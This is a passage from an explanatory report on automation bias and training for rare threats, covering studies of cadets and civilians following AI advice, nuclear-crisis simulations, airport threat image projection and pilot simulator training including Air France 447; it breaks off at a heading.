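The paper gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers and doesn't explain why one set is about half the other. In both, the cadets switched roughly 40% less often than the public. But someone who switches may be correcting an error, so switching is not itself a mistake.

The figures for wrong advice are more informative. They cover only the easy rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 rounds and the public in 143 of 1,592, but these round totals apparently include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were about twice as high, at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

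The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to believe. If the AI was right in about half of the rounds, rejecting correct advice in 45% of all rounds would mean that people rejected about nine-tenths of the correct advice they received. The count probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The similar figures for the two groups are therefore weak evidence that cadets are as averse to algorithms as everyone else.

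The test also measured only one form of automation bias. It included no cases in which people could fail to act because the machine gave no alert, which is how a warning crew might miss an attack.

### Does training explain the gap?

Kahn and colleagues used a questionnaire to compare the public with West Point cadets, who are all taught about working with AI and expect to use it in combat. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but also more worried about its dangers. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed.

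The cadets also changed their answers more often when the survey described the adviser as well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it did not (4.6%). For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets' response was sensible given what they knew, but it could not help them because the descriptions were meaningless.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove training was the cause. Cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and the academy selects its students. Of the 529 cadets invited, 45% completed the survey, in return for a tiny amount of course credit. All of them attended an American academy and 72% were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43% were men.

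The three years between the surveys are another problem. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. But they also attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to the tools that appeared after 2022. Civilian students had access to those tools too, and by 2025 many had probably seen a chatbot present a wrong answer as certain.

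The cadets were also much better at the task. There were only two possible answers, so the public's 52% in practice means that the typical civilian did little better than guessing, even with unlimited time. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, and has good reason to take it from an adviser with extensive training. Some of what the study counts as automation bias may be a reasonable response to not knowing the answer.

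Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found that the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60% lower than the public's. But each score came from only five answers. The public's scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, and it would have been 0.22 if everyone had guessed. Most of the variation in the public's scores was therefore luck, so adjusting for the scores can remove only a small part of the effect of real skill.

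The larger survey gives more reason to suspect that skill explains the cadets' behaviour. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, analysed all 9,000 participants, about 1,000 from each country. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for people with perfect scores. Those with perfect scores also switched more often for a well-tested AI (20%) than for one still in testing (16%), while low scorers switched about equally often for both. So members of the general public who were good at identifying aircraft behaved much like the cadets, though few of them can have had a West Point education.

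Experience has a similar effect among radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestions were right, inexperienced and very experienced readers were both about 80% accurate. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for the inexperienced readers and 46% for the very experienced.

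If skill is the main explanation, an army would do better to teach crews to identify aircraft than to lecture them about AI. West Point could check this by randomly choosing which cadets take an AI course first, then testing everyone before the rest begin the course. The two groups should be about equally good at the task and equally used to chatbots.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They combined answers about knowledge, familiarity and experience into one score. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest score, 25% for those near the middle, and 16% for those with the highest. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

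A high switching rate alone doesn't establish automation bias, because half of the advice was right. A better measure is the share of switches that corrected a mistake. Among participants who had done badly in practice, that share was about half for those who knew little about AI and nearly 70% for those with the highest levels of knowledge. This suggests that the more knowledgeable participants were better at telling good advice from bad, though few people scored that high, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

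If knowledge causes the pattern, a short introductory course could make a wary crew overconfident. Even a longer course may not prevent overreliance on AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors who received only unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those who received deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors.

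### Advice about killing and nuclear attack

People may follow bad AI advice even when the stakes are high. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments in which participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians and then received advice from a robot. The researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, according to UC Merced's *Study*, a news article about the work. Participants' first choices were right about 70% of the time, but after the robot's unreliable advice, their final choices were right about 50% of the time. Interviews suggested that they took the task seriously.

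Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises an undergraduate thesis on how people use AI advice about a nuclear attack. The 113 participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they saw 25 warning indicators and had 1 minute 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment, supposedly from an AI that had analysed the same indicators.

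After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. For one group the AI was reliable throughout, while for another it once estimated an absurdly high risk in a quiet situation. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a strike.

In that crisis, 31.4% of the people with the reliable AI launched (about 11 people), compared with 8.8% of those with no AI (about 3) and 9.1% of those who had seen the AI fail (about 4). The AI had no information that the participants lacked, so those who followed its advice to launch had little justification beyond its good record.

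Tao acknowledges that the study tested only one crisis, that its sample was unrepresentative, and that 68% of participants reported no significant relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a person, so participants may have deferred to the advice because it seemed expert, not because it came from an AI.

The most interesting result for training is that a single failure by the AI seemed to remove the bias. But both that failure and the test scenario were false alarms. Participants may have learned to discount this AI's alarms without learning to judge whether an alarm was real. If so, they might also have ignored a real one. Unlike a real warning crew, they also found out how each practice crisis ended.

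People may also be selective about when they trust a machine. In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, Pogrebna and Paul (2026) describe a workshop in which military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through a simulated nuclear crisis with AI inputs. Participants tended to accept the AI's input when it supported their existing views and dismiss it when it did not. The workshop did not measure how often this happened. If it is common, AI advice to calm down will have little effect on a frightened crew.

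### Which remedies have researchers tested?

A remedy has to stop people from following wrong advice without making them reject right advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends measuring responses to right and wrong advice separately.

#### Forming a view first

"Cognitive forcing" means making people think before they can accept a machine's answer, for example by having them commit to their own answer first. The idea came from checklists and diagnostic time-outs in aviation and medicine. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), it has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have in one-off decisions. But in an experiment with 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three versions failed, especially with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

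Everyone in the West Point experiment also answered before seeing any advice, as did the participants who had to tell fighters from civilians. Many still abandoned correct answers, so answering first does not reliably prevent this mistake, though error rates might have been higher if participants had seen the advice first.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier work in which the measures that most reduced over-reliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. An officer on a quiet shift may start entering a token answer just to see the machine's, and a Patriot crew with under ten seconds may not have time to answer first.

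#### Practising with a machine that fails

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings made people less likely to pick up an AI's biases. But *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a review written for nuclear regulators, concludes that aviation training works better when it exposes people to deliberate failures than when it only warns them. It describes pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but did so in a simulator. Similarly, the cadets' cautious answers on a questionnaire may not predict how they would act.

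With enough practice, people can also learn how reliable a machine's stated confidence is. *Learning to Trust* (2026) measured this by comparing how often an AI was right at each confidence level with how often participants believed it was right. If an AI is right 60% of the time when it claims 90% confidence, and people believe it 80% of the time, the error at that level is 20 percentage points. The overall error was the average across levels, weighted by the number of trials. It shrank with practice, even when the AI's confidence was systematically misleading. A crew could learn this way from ordinary radar tracks if someone later established what each one was. What the crew learned would apply in an attack only if each confidence level corresponded to the same accuracy there.

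#### Stating uncertainty

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI, who saw deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, based on the average of three AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of showing ChatGPT's test accuracy from that of the traffic light.

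Neither the accuracy figure nor the check by other models would be easy to reproduce for a missile attack. There is no test set of real attacks for calculating accuracy. Other models could flag an error that only one of them makes, but if all of them had learned from the same peacetime data, they might all be wrong and still show a green light.

#### Explanations

Experiments on whether explanations from the machine reduce over-reliance have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations helped only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. In a medical experiment that Stein describes, a biased AI lowered doctors' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, but the difference was not significant.

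*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that, on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, people who saw explanations of the AI's answers were the most likely both to accept right answers and to overrule wrong ones. In another of its studies, which used RAVEN reasoning puzzles, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. Explanations may have helped more on the LSAT because people could check them against the text of the question. An air-defence officer could similarly check a claim that an aircraft is descending by looking at its altitude, but could not as easily check a claim that its behaviour resembles an attack.

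#### More people, or more responsibility

Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had failed to flag, perhaps because each member assumed someone else was checking. People who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, but a duty to follow procedures did not reduce errors in the same way. A commander could therefore make one named officer responsible for checking the sensors whenever the machine raises an alarm or fails to raise one when it should.

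### How much of this applies to a trained crew?

Very little of the evidence comes from trained teams facing rare events. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 54 experiments on human-AI teams from papers published before April 2025. Most paired one person with one AI, and games were the most common setting. Seven papers concerned aviation, the military or space, but none of them involved waiting for an attack that almost never comes. Their tasks were teaching drones to move, landing a spacecraft in a game, maintaining a spacecraft, diverting an aircraft in an emergency, hunting targets in a video game and, in two cases, taking reconnaissance photographs.

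The review included only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it left out relevant work under other names, such as the Navy's research after the Vincennes. Hughes and Habli also warn against applying results from one kind of team to another. In the most common arrangement, an AI advises one person, who makes the decision. But a missile warning centre has several officers, who can correct each other or spread a mistake.

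The machines in these experiments were also wrong far more often than an army would accept. The advice was wrong about half the time at West Point, in half the cases for the doctors who received errors, and on 12 of the last 40 mammograms for the radiologists. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A crew with a highly accurate machine might therefore do worse than the cadets when the machine fails.

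Testing that directly would take many hours per participant. If a machine were wrong once in 1,000 rounds, each participant would need about 1,000 rounds to see one error. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete a survey with ten test rounds, so at that pace each error would take about 20 hours. An army could do this with a few hundred officers, but as Tao points out, a real operator might see months or years of reliable service before the machine fails, which is much longer than 20 hours.

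## Airport screeners and false threats inserted into real work

An airport screener inspects X-ray images of bags all day and may never see a real bomb. Many airports therefore insert stored pictures of bombs, guns and knives into the images of real passengers' bags without warning, then tell the screener moments later that the threat was not real. This method, called threat image projection, has more data behind it than most substitutes for a rare event.

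### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers search cluttered, X-ray-like pictures for tools. A tool appeared in half of the pictures in one condition and in 2% in the other. When tools were rare, the volunteers missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms.

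People can miss far more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30 or 40% only because targets became rarer.

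Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe's group asked radiologists to read 100 breast-screening cases, half of them with cancer. With the radiologists' consent, the researchers also inserted the same 100 cases into a hospital's normal work over many months, so that cancer stayed rare. There, the radiologists missed about 30% of the inserted cancers, more than twice the share they missed when half of the cases had cancer. Newly trained airport screeners showed a similar effect.

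One explanation would be that people stop seeing rare targets. The evidence points more to a change in what they are willing to report. Psychologists distinguish sensitivity (d′), which is how well someone can tell threats from harmless objects, from the criterion (c), which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a threat. In the standard model,

share of threats found = Φ(d′/2 − c)

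share of harmless bags stopped = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For illustration, take a screener with a sensitivity of 2.5 and 1,000 bags, of which 20 contain a threat.

| Criterion | Threats missed | Harmless bags stopped | Total errors in 1,000 bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (c = 0) | 11% | 11% | 106 |
| Stricter (c = 0.75) | 31% | 2% | 28 |

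The screener's eyesight is equally good in both rows. With the stricter criterion, the screener misses almost three times as many threats but makes far fewer mistakes overall. Anyone who tries only to minimize mistakes will therefore drift towards the stricter criterion when threats are rare. This is the wrong choice at an airport, because a missed bomb does far more harm than an unnecessary search.

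Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target (by 1.8 standard deviations on average) but had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from non-targets. The true increase in reluctance may be smaller, since small studies tended to report the most extreme results. Few of the experiments made targets rarer than 1 in 100, so they provide little evidence about events as rare as a bomb in a bag.

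The shift was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. If nearly every picture is harmless, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Missile warning officers get the same kind of feedback from their false alarms.

How often a particular item appears also seems to affect whether people find it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-search game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Unless the rarest items were also harder to recognise, this suggests that showing screeners more guns may do little to help them find an unusual bomb.

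### Short bursts of frequent targets

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven increased detection. In that one, volunteers looked for guns and knives, which were rare, and received no feedback on most of the images. Partway through, they saw a short burst of images in which half contained a weapon, and they learned after each image whether they had been right. They then found more of the rare weapons outside the burst. They also raised more false alarms, so the burst probably worked at least partly by making them more willing to report a weapon.

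Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, repeated the test with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. Some students had a burst of 50 extra trials with feedback, half of them containing a T. The others had 50 extra trials, all containing a T, scattered through the session, which is similar to how airports insert false threats. Both methods improved detection of Ts in the ordinary trials by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

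In a second experiment, students searched for either a T or an O, and for some of them every extra trial contained the same letter. Those students became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other one. When Becker and colleagues tracked people's eyes in a similar task, people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter that appeared most often in the extra trials.

Another experiment left out the feedback for some students. Their detection of the frequently inserted letter still improved, which suggests that the extra targets work mainly by making people expect targets more often. Feedback did seem to help with the letter inserted less often.

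Inserted targets are not always the best remedy. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports an experiment in which they did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each case.

### How threat image projection works

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method worked at a European airport.

1. The X-ray machine takes a picture of a weapon from a stored library and merges it with the image of a passenger's bag, at a random position.
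2. The screener inspects the image and presses a button if it seems to contain a threat.
3. A message immediately shows whether the machine had inserted a weapon.
4. If it had, the screener inspects the same bag again without the artificial weapon.
5. If it had not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.

Screeners also need to know when they miss an inserted threat. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a message that appears if the screener fails to report an inserted weapon within a set time.

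The second inspection in step 4 matters because the bag could also contain a real weapon. Step 5 is risky because a screener who sees almost only artificial threats may come to read "no artificial weapon" as "no weapon", when that message should make a suspicious object more worrying.

The machines were set to insert an image of a weapon in 2.9% of bags, or about one in 34. That is far more often than real bombs appear, but within the 2 to 5% range that most laboratory studies use for rare targets. Projection at this rate should therefore reduce the effect of rarity without removing it.

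There is some evidence that projection helps in practice. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection improved at airports that adopted it compared with airports that did not. The screeners also found the work more engaging. But performance data from the American system are secret, so outsiders cannot check how much projection helps there.

### How many images make a reliable score?

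Airports also use projection to grade screeners. Under European Union rules, a screener who finds too few of the inserted weapons needs extra training, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores. This would be unfair if the scores mostly reflected luck, since one screener may get an obvious pistol and another a bomb hidden behind a laptop.

Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 inserted images seen by 728 screeners over four years. They estimated reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. It ranges from 0, when scores are pure chance, to 1, when chance plays no part. They repeatedly split each screener's images into two random groups and checked whether the people who did well on one group also did well on the other.

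In the first two and a half years, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts what happens if a test becomes k times as long:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the original reliability. Doubling the number of images from 100 to 200 gives 2 × 0.7 / (1 + 0.7), or about 0.82. Doubling it again to 400 gives about 0.90. Each doubling adds less than the one before. The researchers found that the formula matched their data well.

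Testers generally accept a reliability of 0.7 for comparing groups but recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching that level became harder at the airport over time.

| Reliability | Images needed in first half-year | Images needed in last half-year | Screeners who saw too few in last half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 82% |
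| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 100% |

By the end, the airport could not have graded most of its screeners fairly on half a year of images, because nearly all of them scored so high that their scores barely differed. The screeners may have improved, but they may also have learned to recognise the images. Each library held about 1,000 images, which showed only about 250 objects from four angles each, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year. Buser and colleagues could not tell the two explanations apart. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

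A more basic weakness of the score is that it counts only the inserted weapons a screener finds, so someone who pressed the button for every bag would score 100%. The airport's system also counted all rejected bags, but many of those had ordinary problems such as too much liquid, so the count could not show how often a screener had wrongly suspected a weapon. A rising score might therefore mean that a screener had become better at spotting weapons, or just more willing to report them. Some systems for checked baggage can also measure false alarms, because they show prepared images of complete bags, including some without weapons.

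### Checking the scores with real objects

Practice at finding artificial weapons is only useful if it helps screeners find real ones. Airports can check this with covert tests, in which people posing as passengers carry real prohibited objects through security. Buser and colleagues compared the projection scores of 474 screeners with their results in covert tests (the paper gives the number of tests as both 1,184 and 1,194).

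Screeners found the hidden object in 79% of the tests. A projection score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding it, equivalent to a detection rate of about 85% instead of 79%. The link is modest, and an earlier study by other researchers found such a link in only one of its two datasets.

Screeners also found a larger share of the projected weapons than of the real objects, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners with each other or with their own earlier results.

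Covert tests cannot replace projection, because there were only about two and a half per screener in four years, far too few to grade individual screeners. But they can test skills that projection cannot, such as hand searches and pat-downs, and they remind screeners that a weapon may be real.

Covert tests may not show how well screeners would detect a real threat, because auditors choose the object and where to hide it, and a terrorist may think of something they did not. These choices strongly affect the results. The odds of finding the object in the most difficult tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest. The study also covered only one airport, and much of the other research on projection comes from the same Swiss group, so results from elsewhere would be valuable.

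### Unrealistic images and unknown weapons

If the inserted weapons look fake, screeners may learn to spot fakes. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would try to hide it. The problem affected 65% of the images with the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the weapon inside a bag.

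These flaws seem to have made the task only slightly easier. For *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 83 other screeners search the same 600 images, with and without the weapons. Weapons that lay at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to find. The researchers estimate that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The estimate does not cover implausible hiding places such as the purse. It also covers only projected weapons, so it cannot show whether years of looking for odd angles make screeners worse at finding real ones.

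A more serious limit is that a library can hold only weapons that somebody has thought of. In the experiment with letters, practice with one target did not help people find a target that never appeared in the extra trials. Practice may carry over better between real weapons, because most pistols look somewhat alike. Wolfe's burst helped even though its guns and knives were different from the ones that people later had to find. So projection probably prepares screeners for a new model of pistol, but may not prepare them for a bomb that looks like nothing in the library.

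### When the machine also looks for explosives

The X-ray machines at the airport in the large study inserted false threats but did not automatically detect real ones. Newer equipment does both. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes systems that mark areas of a cabin bag that might contain explosives. These systems are especially useful for detecting explosives without detonators or wires, which even well-trained screeners can mistake for harmless organic material.

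Where airports use these systems, screeners now have to decide whether each mark is right and keep searching the bags that have no mark. What matters now is how well the screener and the machine perform together. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) examined this with airport screeners in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*.

The second task can lead to automation bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine marks 90% of bombs and the screener accepts every correct mark. If the screener also finds 80% of the unmarked bombs, the team misses 2% of all bombs. If the screener relaxes and finds only 40% of the unmarked bombs, the team misses 6%, three times as many, even though the machine is just as accurate.

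Projection could train screeners to keep looking, but only if some of the inserted bombs have no mark. If one in ten were unmarked, as in the example, and the machine still inserted threats in 2.9% of bags, an unmarked bomb would appear in about one in 345 bags, making it a rare target too. An airport could insert more of them, though screeners would come to think the machine was worse than it is. That seems acceptable at an airport, because too much suspicion leads only to some extra searches.

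### Could missile warning crews train this way?

Projection gives airport screeners more frequent practice than missile warning crews get. The average screener saw 345 inserted threats in half a year, so it took less than eight weeks to see 100. A warning crew doing one exercise a week would need almost two years. The airport method depends on three things that are hard to reproduce when putting false attacks on a warning crew's screens.

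Inserting false threats into real work requires that operators can easily take a second look. A screener who finds an artificial gun can check the bag again while the passenger waits, but a real missile keeps flying while the crew deals with a false one. The real sensor data would have to stay visible throughout a missile test, and a false missile could never be allowed to hide a real one.

Inserting false threats into real work also requires a safe way to reveal the test. At an airport, nobody but the screener needs to act before a message reveals that the threat was false. In missile warning, others might act before the truth is known, as they did when simulated data leaked into NORAD's live display in 1979. A false attack would therefore have to be confined to one crew's screens until the crew had responded and learned that it was a test.

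Even then, crews could learn the wrong lesson from the message. If a crew saw one false attack a week and real attacks came once in 1,000 years, there would be about 52,000 tests for every real attack. A screener can treat every alarm as real because doing so takes seconds, but a warning crew might learn to wait for the message saying it was a test, and would lose that time in a real attack. Worse, a software fault could cause a real attack to be labeled as a test.

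The third requirement is realistic examples. Airports can X-ray real guns for their image libraries, then use covert tests to check whether practice with the images helps. Warning centres have recordings of other countries' missile tests, which could be good for practising how to recognise a single launch. But nobody has a recording of a mass nuclear attack, and warning centres can't run covert tests by having real missiles fired at their own country.

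The method looks most promising for the routine work of classifying single launches. An analyst could receive recorded launches mixed with ordinary detections, on a copy of the live data that no other command post can see, while a colleague watches the real feed. At one inserted launch per shift and five shifts a week, the analyst would see 100 in 20 weeks. Some detections would have to be harmless but suspicious, so that the score also counted false alarms.

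## Airline pilots and simulator training for surprise

Airlines can't shut down an engine with passengers on board to test the pilots, so pilots practise emergencies in a flight simulator, a copy of the cockpit in which a computer calculates how the aircraft would respond to the controls. Other professions that prepare for rare disasters often model their own training on this. Simulator training works very well for emergencies that pilots have rehearsed, but much less well when the same emergencies occur in an unfamiliar form.

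### Why flight simulators work

Engineers understand the physics of flight well enough to calculate how much height an aircraft gains as it loses speed when a pilot raises the nose without adding thrust, and they can check the calculation against a real aircraft. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the official French investigation of an airliner crash, explains how regulators approve a training simulator. They compare its behaviour with measurements from the aircraft's flight tests, and an expert pilot flies it for two or three hours to judge whether the controls, noise and vibration feel right. The approval normally lasts a year.

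Real flights provide further checks. The data recorder on the crashed airliner held 1,300 kinds of measurement, and investigators compared the recorded flight path with a simulated one. Incident reports supply realistic problems. *Human Contributions to Safety Data Testbed Flight Simulation Study* used simulator scenarios based on disturbances that pilots had often described to the Aviation Safety Reporting System and similar programmes.

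Some of the skill pilots gain in simulators transfers to real aircraft. In an FAA-funded experiment, pilots trained on cheap desktop simulators and then had to recover a real aerobatic aeroplane from serious upsets, in which an aircraft ends up at a dangerous angle or speed. They did better than pilots without the training, but they lost considerably more height than pilots experienced in such manoeuvres normally would.

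Pilots may not be able to apply the skill far beyond what they have practised. In a report for NASA, Gawron and Jones (2002) found that all 40 pilots they tested recovered from an upset caused by wind shear (a sudden change in the wind), and took this as clear evidence that training works. But few of the pilots knew how to bank to lower a nose that was too high, and the pilots recovered poorly from stalls caused by ice.

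### Bainbridge's argument about automation

Pilots depend on simulators partly because the autopilot now does most of their ordinary flying. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this is a problem. The paper is mainly about industrial plants but takes some of its examples from cockpits.

Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people with the rest, which usually includes taking over when the machine fails. But someone who only watches a machine gets no practice at controlling it, and physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a plant smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. Bainbridge argued that after years of monitoring, an experienced operator may have become a novice again. The operator also tends to take over when something is wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

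Knowledge fades too, because people are quickest to recall what they use often. Someone who has been controlling a process has an understanding of what it is doing and what it will do next, which a person who has to take over suddenly lacks. Some plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this understanding.

The problem could grow with time, because the first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, but their successors would never have had that experience. More reliable automation also gives operators fewer chances to practise, so the operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training. Hospitals now have a similar worry about doctors who work with AI.

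Casner, Geven and Recker (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the mental tasks involved, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Losing these mental skills may therefore matter more than losing physical skill.

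### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. At 2:10 a.m., the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

The BEA used the flight recorders to reconstruct what followed. One co-pilot took the controls and pulled the nose up, while moving the stick almost from one side to the other to keep the wings level. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, his colleague said, "we've lost the speeds". The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and slowed. The colleague told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose a little, but not enough to stop the climb.

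A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose. The co-pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. After about a minute, all the airspeed displays agreed again, so the original fault was over, but by then the aircraft was stalling. When the captain returned at 1 minute 37 seconds, it was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. None of the three pilots had identified the stall when the aircraft hit the sea at 4 minutes 23 seconds, killing everyone on board.

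The stall warning made things worse. It stopped when the measured speed became very low, which was when the stall was deepest. Lowering the nose was the right action, but it brought the readings back into range and set the warning off again. At least twice, the co-pilot responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped, giving him immediate feedback that favored the wrong action.

In level flight the aircraft would have held its height almost unaided, and the pilot mainly needed to make small corrections to keep the wings level. His large sideways control movements resemble those of the novice Bainbridge described. But neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, so the problem was less that their skill had faded than that they had never acquired it. Bainbridge had feared this would happen to later generations.

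All three pilots had practised losing their airspeed displays in a simulator, the one at the controls only four months earlier, but the exercise was very different from the real event.

| | Simulator exercise | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Below 10,000 feet | 35,000 feet |
| Messages from the computer | None | Many, but none that named the airspeed fault |
| Did the crew expect it? | Yes | No |

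The BEA thinks these differences may explain why the crew never connected the fault with the procedure they had learned. The co-pilots had practised responding to stall warnings under the same conditions, at low altitude and when they expected the warning.

Earlier flights suggest that the crew was not unusually weak. The BEA studied flights on which Airbus crews had lost their airspeed displays in cruise, and found that none had carried out the emergency manoeuvre. Almost all the crews who heard a stall warning had thought it irrelevant. Because those flights had stayed close to their intended paths, the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities considered the risk under control. They had judged the crews' responses by the harmless results, which is the usual mistake about near misses.

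Experience with unusual conditions seems to help. In an A320 simulator experiment with 16 pilots, test pilots reacted to unreliable airspeed in 23 seconds on average, while airline pilots took 43. Test pilots differ from airline pilots in more than their training, so the gap may overstate what training can achieve. Still, the 20-second gap is almost half the time between the first fault and the continuous stall warning on Air France 447.

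### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

In an experiment published in 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots for this weakness. They used three emergencies that airline pilots practise: a stall, wind shear near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots faced each one first as they had practised it and then unexpectedly, in circumstances that training did not usually include.

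*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a news release about the experiment, reports that all 18 pilots responded correctly to every emergency in its familiar form. When the emergencies came in an unfamiliar form, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, they also took longer to respond.

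The same pilots took both tests, so the difference can't come from one group being more skilled. But in the surprise test, the pilots did not know what was coming, and the emergency also looked different. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of shock from the difficulty of recognising the problem. Geven, an airline pilot, stressed recognition, which pilots have to learn but cannot practise in a drill when they know what will fail and when.

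This result is a problem for anyone who uses drills to certify crews. An examiner who saw only the first test would have given all 18 pilots full marks, but crashes tend to involve problems of the second kind. The Flight Safety Foundation points out that pilots routinely practise engine failures, fires and loss of cabin pressure, while most of the critical events in recent accidents were highly unusual.

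### Practising with variety

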